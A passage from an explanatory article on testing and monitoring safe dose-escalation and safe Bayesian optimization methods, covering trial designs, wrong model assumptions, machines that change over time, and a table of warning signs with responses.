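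Doctors may also change a cohort's size because of what they have seen, so Park and colleagues tested three further patterns. After a DLT, doctors added a fourth patient to the current cohort, planned four for the next cohort, or planned only two for the next cohort. Average accuracy changed by less than half a point. Exposure above the MTD varied more, but adding a fourth patient to the current cohort usually reduced it slightly.

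These results suggest that the number of patients is adequate, provided the team records every DLT. If a patient leaves because of a side effect that nobody reports, the dose looks safer than it is, and changing the cohort size doesn't correct for that.

The test could not include the 3+3 design, because it has no rule for most of these changes, although 42 of the 45 trials had used it or a variation. *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* (Li, Zhou and Yan, 2024) reviewed 256 cancer trials published from 2020 to 2022. About 74% used the 3+3 design, down from 88% in an earlier review, while the share using model-based designs had risen to about 10%.

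In the same review, 48% of dose-escalation trials never reached the MTD. Some may have stopped for a good reason, such as the drug already having its full effect at a lower dose. Even so, the figure suggests that the case in which every dose is safe is an important one to test. A design that performs well only when the MTD lies in the middle of the dose list may perform poorly in the next trial, where the MTD could lie elsewhere. Only 2.3% of the trials found even the lowest dose too toxic, but failing to stop does the most harm in that case.

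### Giving a controller wrong assumptions

Tests of a controller should include simulated machines that break the program's assumptions. If the simulated machine has exactly the noise and steepness that the program expects, the test mostly confirms what the proof already showed. Stenger and colleagues stress that safety depends heavily on the settings of the statistical model.

Most safe tuning programs assume that measurement noise is equally large at every setting and that extreme errors are very rare. In *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) simulated a case where neither assumption held. The noise grew in proportion to the setting and produced large errors more often than a normal distribution would. A standard program then moved too far and violated the safety limit.

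The test was severe because the noise had a scale of 0.1 at a setting of 0.5, while the standard program assumed 0.00001. The failure therefore doesn't show how small an error in the assumed noise level could cause harm. An engineer could find out by repeating the simulation with noise two, five and ten times as large as the program assumes.

The researchers' own program stayed safe. Before each decision, it draws many random noise values and uses the largest as its allowance for error. With their settings and a single measured quantity, it needs 71 draws in the first round and 171 in the 200th. But a person has to specify what kind of noise to draw, so this method can also fail if that description is wrong. In a second simulation, which assumed normally distributed noise, the program tuned a robot arm for 200 rounds without a violation.

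*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) deals with safety limits that people can estimate but never observe directly. A test for such a system should include errors in the estimate as well as ordinary measurement noise.

On the dial from the first section, the true steepness is 1 and harm begins just above 5. The table shows how far a program starting at 2 gets with exact readings and different assumed limits.

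| Assumed steepness | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | Harm on the second test, at 5.33 |
| 1.1 | Certified to just under 5 after four tests |
| 2 | Certified to 4.81 after four tests |
| 4 | Certified to 4.05 after four tests |
| 8 | Certified to 3.24 after four tests |

An assumed value 10% too low does harm almost at once, while one eight times too high only slows the program down. When readings are noisy, however, a high value can stop the program from moving at all, as Fiedler and colleagues found with the complexity bound in SafeOpt. A test should therefore try values that are too low and too high, and record both violations and runs in which the program never moves.

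### Machines that change during the test

Slow changes can make even the starting set unsafe. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) simulated a circular safe region whose centre moved away and back every 50 rounds. By round 30, the region no longer contained the starting setting. SafeOpt never reclassifies a setting once it has certified it as safe, so it still classed the starting setting as safe.

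Their alternative, TVSafeOpt, certifies a setting only after subtracting the most its margin could change in one round. Setting 4.625 on the dial has a margin of 0.375, so if margins can fall by 0.05 per round, its certificate runs out after eight rounds without a new test. The certified set can therefore shrink, and if it becomes empty, the program stops.

In a simulation of three gas compressors with changing demand and wear, TVSafeOpt's certified sets contained 74% fewer unsafe settings than SafeOpt's, but this caution also meant that they covered 40% less of the true safe region and that the total loss of performance was 75% higher. The user still has to know how fast the machine can change.

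Sudden changes need a different method. Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe (2023), in *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters*, compare every new measurement with the model's prediction. An alarm goes off if:

gap between measurement and prediction > m × (model's uncertainty + noise)

The multiple m grows slowly with the number of tests. With one standard choice of constants and a 10% allowance for false alarms, it is about 4 at the tenth test. If the noise is 0.1 and the uncertainty at a familiar setting is 0.05, a gap of more than 0.6 triggers the alarm. At a new setting with an uncertainty of 0.5, the gap must exceed 2.4. The alarm is therefore least sensitive while the program explores. This is one more reason to return regularly to a familiar setting.

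After an alarm, the program switches to a backup controller, discards its data and starts exploring again. In simulations and real flights with a small drone, the new program remained safe, whereas SafeOpt could fail after a change even if it had finished tuning.

The method's safety proof assumes that the backup controller works under all conditions, that the alarm detects every important change, and that the setting in use at that moment doesn't cause a crash. Li and colleagues object that the alarm may not go off reliably during a change. The first flight after a change is also unprotected, because the program needs that flight's result to detect the change.

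### Warning signs during use

No simulation covers everything that can happen to a patient or a machine, so the team also needs to monitor the rule while it runs. They should agree on the warning signs and how to respond to them before the first test, when nobody has a reason to explain away a bad result. One person should have the authority to stop the work without waiting for a meeting.

| Sign | Action |
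|---|---|
| A result is far from the model's prediction, even if it is good | Hold the dose or switch to the backup policy, and check whether conditions have changed |
| Harm occurs at a setting in the certified set | Withdraw that setting and all others that depend on it, and correct the faulty assumption before moving again |
| Violations exceed the promised rate, such as two in 20 runs under a 1% limit, which has a 1.7% chance if the limit holds | Stop exploring and review the whole rule |
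| A familiar setting gives a worse result than before | Discard or adjust old readings and repeat the tests |
| Harm appears after the observation period | Stop all increases, check everyone already treated and lengthen the wait |
| Drug levels or temperatures are still rising when the next step is due | Wait until they level off, then recalculate the step |
| Doctors or engineers refuse a recommended step | Pause and repair the rule before the next decision |
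| The rule stops moving although every result is good | Gather new evidence about its assumptions, and never loosen them by trial and error on the real system |
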